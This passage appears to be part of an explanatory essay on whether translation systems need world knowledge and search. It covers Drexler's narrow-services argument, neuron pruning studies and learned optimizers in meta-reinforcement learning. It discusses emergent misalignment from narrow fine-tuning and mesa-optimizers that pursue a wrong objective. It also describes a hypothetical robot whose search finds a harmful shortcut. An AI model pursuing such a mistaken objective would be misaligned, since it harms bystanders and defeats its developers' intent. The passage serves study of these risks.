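A good overall score does not show whether a system knows a particular fact, such as how big a playpen is. Some test designers therefore look for sentences in which the correct translation depends on a single fact. In the vase example, changing one word changes the correct pronoun, so a system that always chooses the first noun will get only one version right. *CRoW* (2023), a set of tests of common-sense reasoning, draws on Wino-X, a collection of such sentences in which the system must work out what "it" refers to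 in English. Annotators wrote down the common knowledge that settles each case. For pairs of correct and incorrect translations from Chinese, they wrote down the common knowledge that the incorrect one violated.

A 2020 paper by He and colleagues, with a title based on Bar-Hillel's sentence, introduced a Chinese–English test set called Commonsense-MT. The set has 400 items with an ambiguous word, 450 with ambiguous grammar and no context to resolve it, and 350 with ambiguous grammar in context. Systems have changed so much since then that the early scores are mainly of historical interest.

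Zouhar and colleagues designed their collection for the systems of 2026. Each contributor wrote a text, a correct translation and one or more rules describing the mistake to look for, such as "the word for 'nurse' must not imply women". The text qualified only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke a rule. A second contributor then checked that an expert human could translate it properly. A language model scores each system by checking its translations against the rules, and a translation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

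The table covers 911 of the hardest texts. Six language models checked the translations separately, and the ranges run from the strictest model to the most lenient. The last column shows how the same models scored the translations for general quality without seeing the rules.

| Translator | Translations that pass every rule | General quality, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The human contributors | 90–100% | 62–91 |
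| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 72–95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 76–90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15–23% | 77–89 |
| Kimi K3 | 12–18% | 71–86 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 48–67 |

Part of the gap between people and machines comes from how the texts were selected, since a text qualified only if the human translations passed and most of the machine translations failed. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 also did poorly, and contributors had not been trying to defeat those systems.

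The general ratings are more worrying, because five of the six models rated GPT-5.6 Sol's translations above the human ones even though about two thirds of Sol's contained the mistake the text was designed to provoke. A judge without knowledge of the Greek phrase can't detect the mistake. People also missed some of these mistakes. On a sample of the texts, annotators fluent in both languages gave the human translations 81 points and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68.

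### How often such knowledge matters

These examples may all be valid but rare. A system might get Bar-Hillel's passage right without knowing anything about sizes, because "toy" and "Little John" occur much more often near mentions of playpens than of writing pens. Most ambiguous words have nearby words that help in this way, and much everyday text is routine. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occur, and thought that a whole scientific article might not contain one. He insisted only that as long as they sometimes occur, a service that promises human quality will need a human editor.

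Even if few sentences depend on such knowledge, a long document is likely to contain at least one. If the share is one in a hundred and these sentences are scattered at random, about 10 percent of ten-sentence emails contain at least one, compared with 63 percent of hundred-sentence reports. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, as nobody seems to have measured the true share in ordinary text.

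The yearly WMT contest, in which research groups and companies submit translation systems, gives indirect evidence of what a translator has to know. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with professional annotators judging translations for about half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best in 14 pairs, while the human translations were in the top group in only 6 of 15. The texts were whole documents, and the organizers deliberately chose harder ones for news, speech and social media. If translating a large share of these sentences well had required knowledge that machines lacked, the human translators should have done better.

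Literary texts were the easiest, which is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel's list of what translating a novel requires. But the English ones were two chapters of an amateur story that the organizers had not selected for difficulty, so they were a less severe test than the label suggests. Speech was the hardest, probably more because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts than because the systems lacked knowledge of the world. But Kocmi and colleagues report that the best systems still had trouble with specialist terms, gender and non-standard writing in some languages. Researchers evidently don't regard gender as solved, since the 2026 contest, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, includes a test of gender bias about occupations in translation from Turkish into English.

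Zouhar and colleagues found that contributors needed about ten attempts, on average, to produce one text that qualified. The contributors were trying to break the systems, and many were language researchers, so ordinary users presumably run into such cases much less often. Still, the need for knowledge is easy to overlook. One text from the 2026 contest that Zouhar and colleagues present as easy is an English quotation about someone who was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used a Czech verb for going on a journey, while the human translator wrote that he galloped, evidently because the quotation is about a racehorse. Zouhar and colleagues regard most of the errors annotators marked in this text as matters of taste.

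Developers' figures can look much worse. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 5,000 texts from real use, 56 percent of the outputs of the team's previous translation model had at least one accuracy problem. But a model has many chances to make an error in a long text, language models did the scoring, and a model can mistranslate a word even when it has the knowledge to get it right. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a translation depends on deep knowledge.

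The counter-view is probably right about most sentences, but it is less helpful to a developer who hopes that a translation network will know only about language. Training penalizes the network for every wrong word, including the uncommon ones that depend on the size of a box or the rules of athletics, so it pushes the network to learn such facts even if few sentences require them. There is also no sharp line between patterns and knowledge. A network that has learned from text that toy boxes go into playpens, and that inkstands don't go into fountain pens, has learned part of what Bar-Hillel thought it would need to be given.

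### Knowing and searching

A translator may need a lot of knowledge without needing to search. A network could settle the meaning of "pen" by recalling three sizes and comparing them, without proposing several translations, predicting their effects or improving a draft. In this respect the choice resembles the pool method in regression, which uses the prompt to select something already stored.

Search becomes useful in translation when the choice of rendering for one word depends on the choices for others. Ambiguous words multiply the possible translations of a sentence, and Bar-Hillel estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands. Even if only four words remain ambiguous, with three renderings each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. But if the surrounding text settles each word separately, the system has to weigh only 4 × 3 = 12 options.

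Some translations have to meet several demands at once. One text in the collection is an error message, "The file could not be saved. Please try again.", with an instruction to keep the German under 20 characters. GPT-5.4 Mini left out the second sentence and still used 38 characters. The human translator wrote *Nicht gespeichert.* ("Not saved."), which has 18. A natural way to find such a short translation is to write a version, count the characters, cut something and count again. Puns and verse are similar, since a word that fits the meaning may spoil the joke or the rhyme.

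Such cases are a small minority even among these difficult texts. Zouhar and colleagues used a language model to label what made each text difficult, and a text could have several labels. Of nearly 7,900 labels, 948 were for words with several senses, 1,086 for metaphors and 986 for cultural references. Wordplay, poetry, length limits and puzzles that require reasoning about the text itself together account for about 350, or between 4 and 5 percent.

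Translation systems have long used search procedures written by programmers. In beam search, the usual method, the network gives a probability for each possible next word, and a program outside the network keeps the few most promising beginnings of a translation. Suppose the first word could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation of A has probability 0.3, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. A program that always takes the likeliest word starts with A and ends with a total probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A program that keeps both beginnings can start with B and end with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The network needs no search procedure of its own. Hubinger and colleagues had something close to this in mind when they suggested programming the search by hand.

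Some newer contest entries produce many complete translations and select one, either with a model that estimates quality or by choosing the candidate most similar to the rest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour such systems, presumably because they select for features that raise those scores. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry that asks a language model to translate a text, then asks for a better translation, and uses a separate prompt to compare two candidates.

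Models that write out their reasoning before answering could do this kind of work without a programmer's loop, but in 2025 the reasoning seemed to help little. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, tested 12 models and found that general-purpose ones improved slightly with about 100 tokens of reasoning and then hardly at all, even with 2,000. On Commonsense-MT, more reasoning raised one model's score for ambiguous words by 0.45 points out of 100 and lowered its score for ambiguous grammar without context by 0.78. Making models keep reasoning after they would have stopped usually made the translations worse. Reasoning did help most mid-sized models correct a draft they had already written, and it helped models specially trained on metaphors translate more metaphors.

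The 2026 results are more favourable to reasoning. The Hunyuan team ran ten models on most of that year's WMT test set with and without reasoning, and all ten did better with it, by 0.9 to 8.9 points out of 100 on the team's own measure and by 0.4 to 4.3 on another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most on both, but it was one of the two judges behind the team's measure. The team's new model, which uses only about 3 billion weights at a time and does not write out any reasoning, scored 81.1 on the second measure, compared with 81.7 for GPT-6.1-Sol with reasoning. The gap was wider on the team's measure, at 85.6 to 89.5. All the scores come from language models, which can miss the same mistakes as the translators they judge.

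Extra effort also does little for a system that can't identify the knowledge it lacks. When Zouhar and colleagues gave the models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.2 to 89.8 percent. Many of the rules gave away the answer, for instance by stating what an ambiguous word meant. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate rose only to 12.9 percent.

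A model that drafts a sentence and then corrects the gender of a pronoun is improving a candidate solution while it runs, so it behaves like a learned optimizer for at least that sentence. But reasoning can also raise the score in a simpler way. A model that first writes "this is about a racehorse" will probably choose a better verb, even if it compares no alternatives.

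## Whether a translation service can be built from a narrow system

Good translation takes wide knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel argued, but a translator can still be narrow if it uses that knowledge only to translate. For this reason, Drexler in 2019 called translation a safe service even at a superhuman level, although he expected the best translators to draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering.

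### Broad knowledge applied to one job

A translation system takes in one text, produces another and stops. Each text is a separate episode, and the job does not include what happens in the world afterwards. Drexler contrasts this with an autonomous company that uses similar knowledge to pursue profit without limits, which he thought could create enormous risks.

He did not think developers could make a translator safe by restricting what it knows. Someone who translates a history of chemistry needs to know both history and chemistry, and knowing some mathematics makes chemistry textbooks easier to translate. He therefore expected developers to divide expertise among overlapping modules wherever this was efficient, so the modules would have no clear boundaries that could serve as a safety mechanism. Google had already trained one network with 278 million weights to translate between 12 pairs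 of languages almost as well as the best networks for single pairs. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages.

The restriction has to come from training instead. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who want speed leave out the seats. Drexler expected the same of a translation system whose developers reward quality and also charge for computing resources. Suppose they give each system the score

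score = quality − c × (billions of weights)

Knowledge of chemistry that takes up a billion weights and adds 0.2 points of quality is worth keeping if c is below 0.2, but not if c is 0.5. An ability to plan vehicle routes that takes up the same space and adds nothing to translation lowers the score for any c above zero, but does not affect it if c is zero. Drexler notes that c need not match the real price of computing, so developers can choose it to shape the system.

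This argument applies only to abilities that don't help with the job. If a network translates better by searching for a good wording, and the improvement outweighs the extra computation, the search raises the same score. Drexler's argument therefore gives reason to expect that an efficient translator won't also plan routes, but not that it will lack a learned optimizer.

Drexler thought many other jobs could follow the pattern of translation, but he called the range of such jobs "an open question". He argued that nobody needs to write a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the scoring and the limits on resources define it implicitly. This means the job is only as restricted as the data and scoring make it.

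In 2023, he acknowledged that language models differed greatly from what he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single general technology turned out to provide translation, programming help and medical answers. He still thought developers could direct general abilities to particular jobs through further training and prompts, though imperfectly. But he found it far from reassuring that the same models can play many kinds of characters, including dangerous agents, depending on the prompt.

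### How developers build translators

Some developers train a network from scratch on sentences paired with their translations. Others fine-tune a general language model on translation. The simplest method is to give a general model an instruction such as "Translate this into Czech" without changing its weights.

General models have the stronger overall record, but much smaller translation models can come close or do better on some languages. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion weights, first for English to Chinese. It scored 1.0, the best possible score, compared with 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6 for GPT-4.1 and 7.1 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. However, these scores are automatic, and Kocmi and colleagues reported that human judges in the same contest often placed Gemini 2.5 Pro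 among the best systems.

The Hunyuan team's small 2026 translation model also came close to GPT-6.1-Sol on automatic scores. General models have a clearer advantage on texts that depend on unusual knowledge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Google Translate on the texts of this kind that Zouhar and colleagues collected.

A language model fine-tuned for translation can do poorly on small languages. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), models tuned for translation did consistently worse than a general one. TowerInstruct-7B, tuned mainly on ten languages with plenty of data, could hardly produce meaningful output in anything but English, even though Spanish was among its tuning languages. The paper suggests that tuning on particular languages may have damaged the model's broader ability to translate. When data were scarce, fine-tuning a general Llama model on Esperanto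 itself worked best, giving competitive results with as few as 100,000 sentence pairs in each direction. With plenty of data but little computing power, a good option was to train a small network from scratch, which could then run on an ordinary processor.

Of these systems, a network trained from scratch on sentence pairs comes closest to being narrow, because its developers train it only to translate. A small fine-tuned model may look just as narrow to a customer, but it began as a general model, and its size doesn't show which of its other abilities remain.

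The job has also become broader. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) added instructions to each text, such as to keep a writer's internet slang and drawn-out spellings, and counted a failure to follow them as an error. The contest also included images as context, although Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that text-only systems could still take part. The output is still a translation, but the system must also understand requests about how to translate, which favours general models.

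### Skills that narrow data may not teach

A network may need broad data to learn a narrow skill at all. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) presents a constructed task for which a network does need it. Another possibility is that developers prefer general models only because those models already exist.

Each input is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits act as switches, and each switch is assigned four hidden positions among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones in that switch's four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do this for all 16 positions together. The researchers wanted the network to learn this combined skill.

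They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the combined skill and the four simple ones, and 27 learned the combined skill. They then trained 40 networks on the combined skill alone. None had learned it after 2 billion examples, although most of the successful networks had needed fewer than 200 million.

In an odd-or-even problem, knowing only some of the positions is almost no help. A learner that knows 15 of the 16 can still only guess the answer, because the last digit can reverse it. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that trains on the simple skills can find each group of four separately and then combine the four intermediate answers, which is far easier. Consistent with this explanation, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, and somewhat more of them succeeded (27 compared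 with 19).

If translating a sarcastic letter builds on simpler skills in a similar way, a developer who trains only on sarcastic letters may need far more data than one who also includes ordinary prose. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that the effect may be much weaker in practice. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from large collections of text. Translation data also contain plenty of simple sentences, so a network trained only to translate may learn the simpler skills anyway.

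The result fits Drexler's position, since he wanted translators to train on very broad text. It fits less well with the advice to restrict training tasks, because broad data give the network more kinds of instances to handle, and the narrow skill may require the extra kinds.

### Removing what the job does not need

A developer could instead start with a general model and remove everything translation doesn't require. This would be easy if each ability had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two separate combined odd-or-even skills, each built on three simple ones.

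They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much this changed the error on the skill they wanted to keep. They then permanently removed neurons, starting with the least important, and retrained the remaining network on that skill for 1,000 steps. This was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so a recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived. Some of the unwanted skill was often recoverable too, even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill. In some networks, however, the unwanted skill disappeared.

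A penalty on the network's weights worked better. For 10,000 steps the researchers trained the network only on the wanted skill and minimized

error + λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

where Σ adds up the square roots for all neurons and λ was 0.001. Four weights of size 1 add 4 to the sum if they belong to four different neurons, but only 2 if they all belong to the same one. Training therefore concentrates the useful weights in a few neurons and shrinks the rest towards zero. After this training, no amount of pruning left a network from which the researchers could recover the unwanted skill.

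The penalty closely resembles the penalty on resource use that Drexler proposed, and here it had the effect he predicted. The experiment also exposes a gap in the simple version of his argument, which assumes that each ability takes up its own space. When two skills share neurons, the unwanted one may take up hardly any extra space, so removing it would save few resources.

The evidence from language models is much thinner. Michaud and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, and removed up to 80 percent of the neurons in the small networks that follow attention. Further training on Python programs recovered much of the lost performance on such programs. For a given size and amount of data, this was more efficient than training a new model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after some retraining, removing neurons at random worked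 about as well as removing those that mattered least for Python, which suggests that the model's knowledge of Python does not occupy a distinct part of the network. They didn't test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities.

Translation contests measure similar things. WMT (2025) asked participants to shrink a general language model and judged the results by translation quality, memory use and speed. Gowda (2026) describes one track for the 2026 edition that starts from a fixed general model and another that allows any model with fewer than 20 billion weights. The comparison is meant to test whether choosing a specialized model works better than compressing a general one. Drexler would have developers reward quality, memory use and speed, but measuring these does not show whether the compressed translator can still write a computer program.

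Whether such removal can work well may depend on what a general model has learned. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if its generality comes from many separate mechanisms, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller network. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be difficult to make. The regression networks are a small example of the second case. Garg's network uses the same fitting procedure for all weight vectors, so nobody could remove its ability to handle a particular one.

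### Specialized models for other kinds of data

Outside translation, *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026) found no evidence that language models had replaced specialized models in general. It reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, time series, chemistry and protein structure. Language models were competitive when there were only a few training examples, or when the data already came with written descriptions.

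In one study he cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series. The simplified systems performed as well or better and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. In another study, researchers used different wordings to describe the same graph, a set of points and connections, to the same language model. The choice of wording changed the model's accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A network designed for graphs processes the connections directly, so its accuracy does not depend on how the graph is described.

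These results support narrow services for many jobs, but they provide little evidence about translation, which is not among the nine kinds of data. Translation's input and output are both language, so a language model does not have the disadvantage it has with graphs. Rezaee also selected the papers by himself, which makes his choices harder to check.

A specialized model can still use a general method. Rezaee discusses TabPFN, a model for tables that contains no language model and performs well mainly because it was trained on a huge range of artificial problems. With some data preparation, it can also forecast time series. Like the regression networks, it accepts a narrow range of inputs but can work out a broad range of solutions. Replacing a language model with a specialist like TabPFN would therefore not reduce the variety of solutions required.

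### A general model behind a narrow interface

Many of the best translators are general models instructed to translate. A customer who sees only a box for the source text and a box for the translation is still using a model that can write code and give medical advice. In 2019 Drexler wrote that abilities far from a system's job, such as the ability to guide vehicles in the case of a translation system, would be "reliably absent". His claim is wrong for these models, so using a model for one narrow task is evidently not enough to make it narrow.

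Drexler could answer that his prediction assumed developers would optimize a system for one job and penalize it for using resources, which isn't how general models are built. The developer of a general model earns money from all its abilities and has no reason to penalize any of them. This answer defends his reasoning, but his prediction then depends on developers building efficient specialized systems even though a general model is already available and often translates better.

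His report also describes a second safeguard, which doesn't depend on removing the abilities. Developers control what information a component receives, what memory it keeps between jobs and which other services it can call. A system that organizes food deliveries has good reason to call services for cooking and transport, but a call to one for making nerve poisons could set off an alarm. A translator that receives one text, has no tools and keeps no memory afterwards has few opportunities to use its other abilities.

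These controls seem more useful than trying to remove abilities from a language model, because there is little evidence that removal works. They become weaker as the interface accepts more kinds of input. Once a translator accepts instructions in ordinary language, it has to distinguish them from the text it should translate, and a sentence such as "Please reply by Friday" could be either.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

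Fine-tuning a general model for one job does not necessarily make it narrow. In 2025 Betley and colleagues drew attention to cases in which narrow fine-tuning made a model's behaviour broadly worse, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer some unrelated questions much worse than others.

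The researchers compared the model's internal values before and after fine-tuning, both on prompts like those in the training set and on the unrelated test questions. The overlap between the changes was moderate or high, which suggests that training on the narrow set shifted the model in similar ways on both. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether training could produce a better-behaved model that fitted the narrow data equally well, but found no strong examples.

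A developer therefore cannot assume that training on a narrow dataset will have narrow effects. Accurate translations may be harmless as training data, and these results do not suggest that every narrow dataset causes misalignment. But a team that tests its model only on translation would not notice if the model's answers to other questions had changed.

Drexler wrote before anyone had described this effect. He would probably reply that a stable product with a specific purpose is easy to test extensively before release, and that a service which only translates gives a damaged model little opportunity to do harm. The second point is reasonable for routine text, though a model with a changed character could also distort the tone or emphasis of a translation. Developers can test the wrong questions, but Zhang and colleagues could partly predict from the model's internal values before the narrow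 training how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers may therefore be able to work out in advance which questions to test.

### Predicting people who pursue aims

Hubinger and colleagues describe a pressure towards learned optimizers that does not depend on the number of instances. People often act as optimizers, comparing options and choosing those that serve their aims. A system that predicts people well may have to reason about such choices, and it could use the same machinery to make its own. They add that this can happen even when the task is not explicitly about people, as long as people produced the training data.

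Translation fits this description closely. Suppose a buyer writes to a seller, "We might be able to look at that figure again." The right translation could be warm or guarded, depending on what the buyer is trying to achieve and how the seller will interpret it. A translator that could work out the buyer's strategy would choose better than one that relied only on the words.

Drexler saw models of people mainly as a benefit. He proposed training systems on news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict which actions people would approve of, and using these predictions to restrain other AI systems. In his view, a model that predicts agents is not itself an agent.

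This reply works against the claim that a translator must adopt the aims of the people whose words it translates. It is weaker against the claim that the translator will contain some optimization, because predicting somebody's plan may require working the plan out. Penalizing resource use doesn't help here either, since modelling the buyer improves the translation enough to outweigh the penalty. However, a network can often avoid this work by recognizing a familiar situation. After training on millions of business letters, it can recognize the usual wording of polite reluctance and translate it without predicting what the buyer will do next.

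The strength of this pressure probably depends more on the kind of text than on the language pair. Product labels and weather reports seldom require guessing anyone's intentions, while courtroom testimony and the dialogue of a novel often do. A developer who wanted to limit the pressure would do better to build separate services for technical manuals and novels than for Finnish and Czech.

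## Optimizing over data in the prompt and optimizing over states of the world

A translation network that contains a learned optimizer might use it to search for wording that fits the source text. In principle, it might also search for wording that makes the reader do something. Only the second kind of search resembles what safety researchers fear. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers with "objective functions and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world". A network that fits a line to the data in its prompt has no such objective, so it is useful to know how much it differs from a network that has one, and what kind of training would give it one.

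### Fitting compared with acting

The table compares the regression network with two systems for delivering a parcel. A route planner finds the fastest way across town and shows it to a driver, while a delivery robot carries the parcel across town itself. The comparison assumes that the regression network takes gradient steps and that the robot searches through possible actions.

| | Regression network | Route planner | Delivery robot |
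|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Weight vectors | Routes on a map | Actions and plans |
| What it scores | Fit to the examples | Predicted travel time | Predicted results, such as the parcel arriving on time |
| Where the score comes from | The outputs given in the prompt | Map and traffic data, with a rule from the programmers | Its model of the streets and an objective that it was given or acquired in training |
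| How far ahead it looks | Not at all | To the end of the route, on the map | To the delivery, or beyond it |
| What the output can affect | One predicted number | The driver's choice of route | Streets, people and whatever the robot perceives next |

The route planner's objective refers to the world, since its map represents real streets, but the planner stops once it has displayed a route. Its output can still have effects, such as a traffic jam if thousands of drivers follow the same advice.

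The regression network's output can have effects too, for example if a bank uses the predicted number to decide on a loan. But the network doesn't compare the effects of answering 6 with those of answering 7. It answers 6 because 6 fits the examples, whereas the robot turns left because of the outcome it predicts for a left turn.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay responding to Hubinger's definition of an optimizer. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one. A bad candidate only wastes computation. A control process gets only one run. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot rewind its flight to test another path. Each turn it makes changes what it can do next.

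Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt is selection, because trying w = 0.5 doesn't change the examples and only the final answer counts. The delivery robot is a controller, but if it plans by simulating routes, it has a selection process inside it. Demski considers planning this way the best known way to build powerful controllers. The search can only be as good as the robot's model of the streets, so it may find a route that looks excellent in the model but is actually closed.

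A controller can steer events without searching. A thermostat corrects the temperature by a fixed rule, and Demski suspects that guided missiles mostly follow formulas too. A system can also search without steering anything, as a network does when it takes gradient steps on the data in its prompt.

Hubinger's definition covers only systems that search. Demski thinks this leaves out some dangerous systems, because a powerful controller without inner search could still be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. If Demski is right, finding no search inside an acting system would reassure us only a little. However, his distinction between selection and control isn't sharp. He suggests that they may be two ways of analysing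 a system rather than two kinds of system, and he ends the essay still somewhat confused about it.

### How the regression network's objective can be wrong

To illustrate a wrong objective, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

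Something similar can happen in regression. Suppose each input has two numbers that are always equal in training. A network could then learn to fit its rule to the first number only, because this is enough to predict every output. If it later receives prompts in which the numbers differ and the output depends on the second, it will still find the best multiple of the first, minimizing a different error from the one its developers care about. The network can also have the right objective but optimize it poorly, as when inputs larger than those in training make a gradient step overshoot.

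In all of these cases, the result is a wrong number. The inner objective contains only quantities from the prompt and has no term for the next prompt, the person who reads the answer or the computer that runs the network. More optimization would only bring the network closer to the minimum of the same error. For the robot, more optimization can lead to worse behavior. If its score counts only arrival time, a more thorough search might find a shortcut through a playground.

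A wrong number can still be dangerous if a hospital uses it to set a dose. But this is the same danger that a faulty instrument poses, and the usual remedies apply, such as checking the system's answers against known cases and using it only within its tested range.

### What the regression result implies about other training

Someone who worries about training in general may find this irrelevant. Training gave the regression network a fitting procedure that no programmer wrote, so training on data that reward good actions might produce a search over actions, with an objective that nobody wrote either.

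The argument is partly right. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then, and thought that producing one in an existing system would probably take an artificial set-up. Regression prompts with a new rule each time are such a set-up, and they worked with very small networks. So if a network fails to learn to plan its actions, the cause isn't a general inability of gradient descent to find iterative procedures.

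But a network trained on the regression data almost has to fit a rule. The result therefore gives some reason to expect planning from data that require planning, but much less reason to expect it from data that are varied without requiring planning.

The regression network also has an advantage that many agents would lack: it does not need to store a goal, because the prompt contains the correct outputs for the examples and the network can measure its error on them. The agent in the maze with red doors has to store in its weights some notion of what to look for, which can be wrong. A network that receives its rewards as inputs falls between these two cases.

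### Networks that learn to explore

In 2016 two groups trained such networks. Hubinger and colleagues later described this work as closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research at the time. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network that they hoped would itself become a second, faster learner. At every step the network received its last action and the reward for it. It kept its memory over several attempts at the same problem and lost it when a new problem began. Training adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a problem, not the reward from each one separately.

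One test used "bandit" problems, in which a player has a limited number of pulls on a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Trying an unfamiliar machine may reveal a better one but uses up a pull. With 50 machines and 10 pulls, the trained network averaged 6.8 wins, slightly more than the 6.5 averaged by the Gittins index, a standard method. With 500 pulls, the network averaged 439 wins, compared with 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random play. The same kind of network played as well as the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning and not from the network's design.

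In another test, the network had two attempts to find a target in each maze, using a first-person view. In small mazes it had not seen in training, its successful paths averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. It had evidently stored the target's location, although it sometimes lost this information and started exploring again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether a network would give up immediate reward to learn something. Each episode gave the network five pulls on a set of eleven machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which machine paid 5. The eleventh machine was the worst choice for immediate reward on the first pull, with an average payout of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. The trained network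 pulled it once and then switched to the machine that paid 5.

Starting with the eleventh machine makes sense only because the score covers more than one pull. A player who does so wins 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while a player who tries the other ten in turn, and stays with the best one if it turns up, averages 11. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that follows this line of research up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes the need to explore as implicit in the same way. Exploration itself earns no reward, but exploring early raises the rewards of later episodes.

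These networks' actions affect what happens, though only in toy worlds, so the networks are controllers in Demski's sense. He counts bandit problems as control because the player has to accept the result of every pull and cannot test a machine without consequences. It is harder to tell whether the networks also search, because a network could play bandits well by keeping a tally for each machine and applying a fixed formula to it.

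Wang and colleagues examined this with a two-step problem. Button A usually leads to the left room and button B to the right, but each leads to the other room a quarter of the time. In each episode, one room pays out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Suppose a player presses B, lands in the left room by chance and gets a reward. A player who repeats whatever worked will press B again, whereas one who considers where the buttons lead will press A. The trained network behaved like the second player, although the algorithm that trained it uses no model of the environment.

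Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues warn that other interpretations are possible. The buttons worked the same way in every episode, so the network could have learned the rule "after a reward in the left room, press A" without planning.

The way the networks learned also reflected assumptions from training. Some trained only on pairs of machines whose chances of paying out added up to 100 percent, so a bad result from one machine was evidence that the other paid out more often. When the machines were unrelated, these networks did worse than networks trained on unrelated machines. Regression networks trained on a limited range of weight vectors fail in much the same way, but their mistaken assumptions lead to poor predictions instead of poor actions.

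### Predicting a learner's next action

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced a similar ability without training their network on reward. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate problems and recorded everything it did, from its poor early attempts to near-perfect play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because the algorithm improved over the course of each record, the transformer had to model both how it was playing and how it would improve to predict its actions accurately.

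To use the transformer, the researchers carried out the actions it predicted and added the results to its prompt. It improved from one attempt to the next, even though its weights were fixed. In one test, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. The key and door could be placed in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer's play still became nearly optimal on placements that were mostly new.

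A transformer trained only on expert play generally failed to learn from its own attempts. When this transformer and one trained on learning histories were both given a record of mediocre play, the first stayed at about that level, while the second improved until it was nearly perfect. Improvement also depended on prompt length. It first appeared when the prompt could hold about one whole attempt, and near-optimal learning needed room for two to four attempts.

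The transformer also did more than reproduce the learning histories it was trained on. Laskin and colleagues trained one version on every tenth episode of a learning history, so each predicted improvement was larger, and it learned from fewer attempts than the original algorithm. In a bandit test, the good machines nearly always had odd numbers during training and even numbers during testing. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from, while a network trained by Duan's method did well only on the pattern it had seen in training.

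This result weakens the idea that a system trained only to predict will not become an agent. The transformer is trained to predict, as in regression, but its training records contain actions and rewards, and the researchers acted on its predictions. The optimization procedure it learned also generalizes to a small extent, since it follows the reward to places where the reward was rare in training.

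Work from 2026 on reinforcement learning through attention, such as Kaneko and Baldwin's, makes the mechanism more plausible but does not show how far it extends. The language models they tested did not have to explore, because the prompt already contained the scores.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models learn mainly from text that is already written, and their predictions in training can't change how it continues. Even so, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a case in which one of them chose words to set up a later word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

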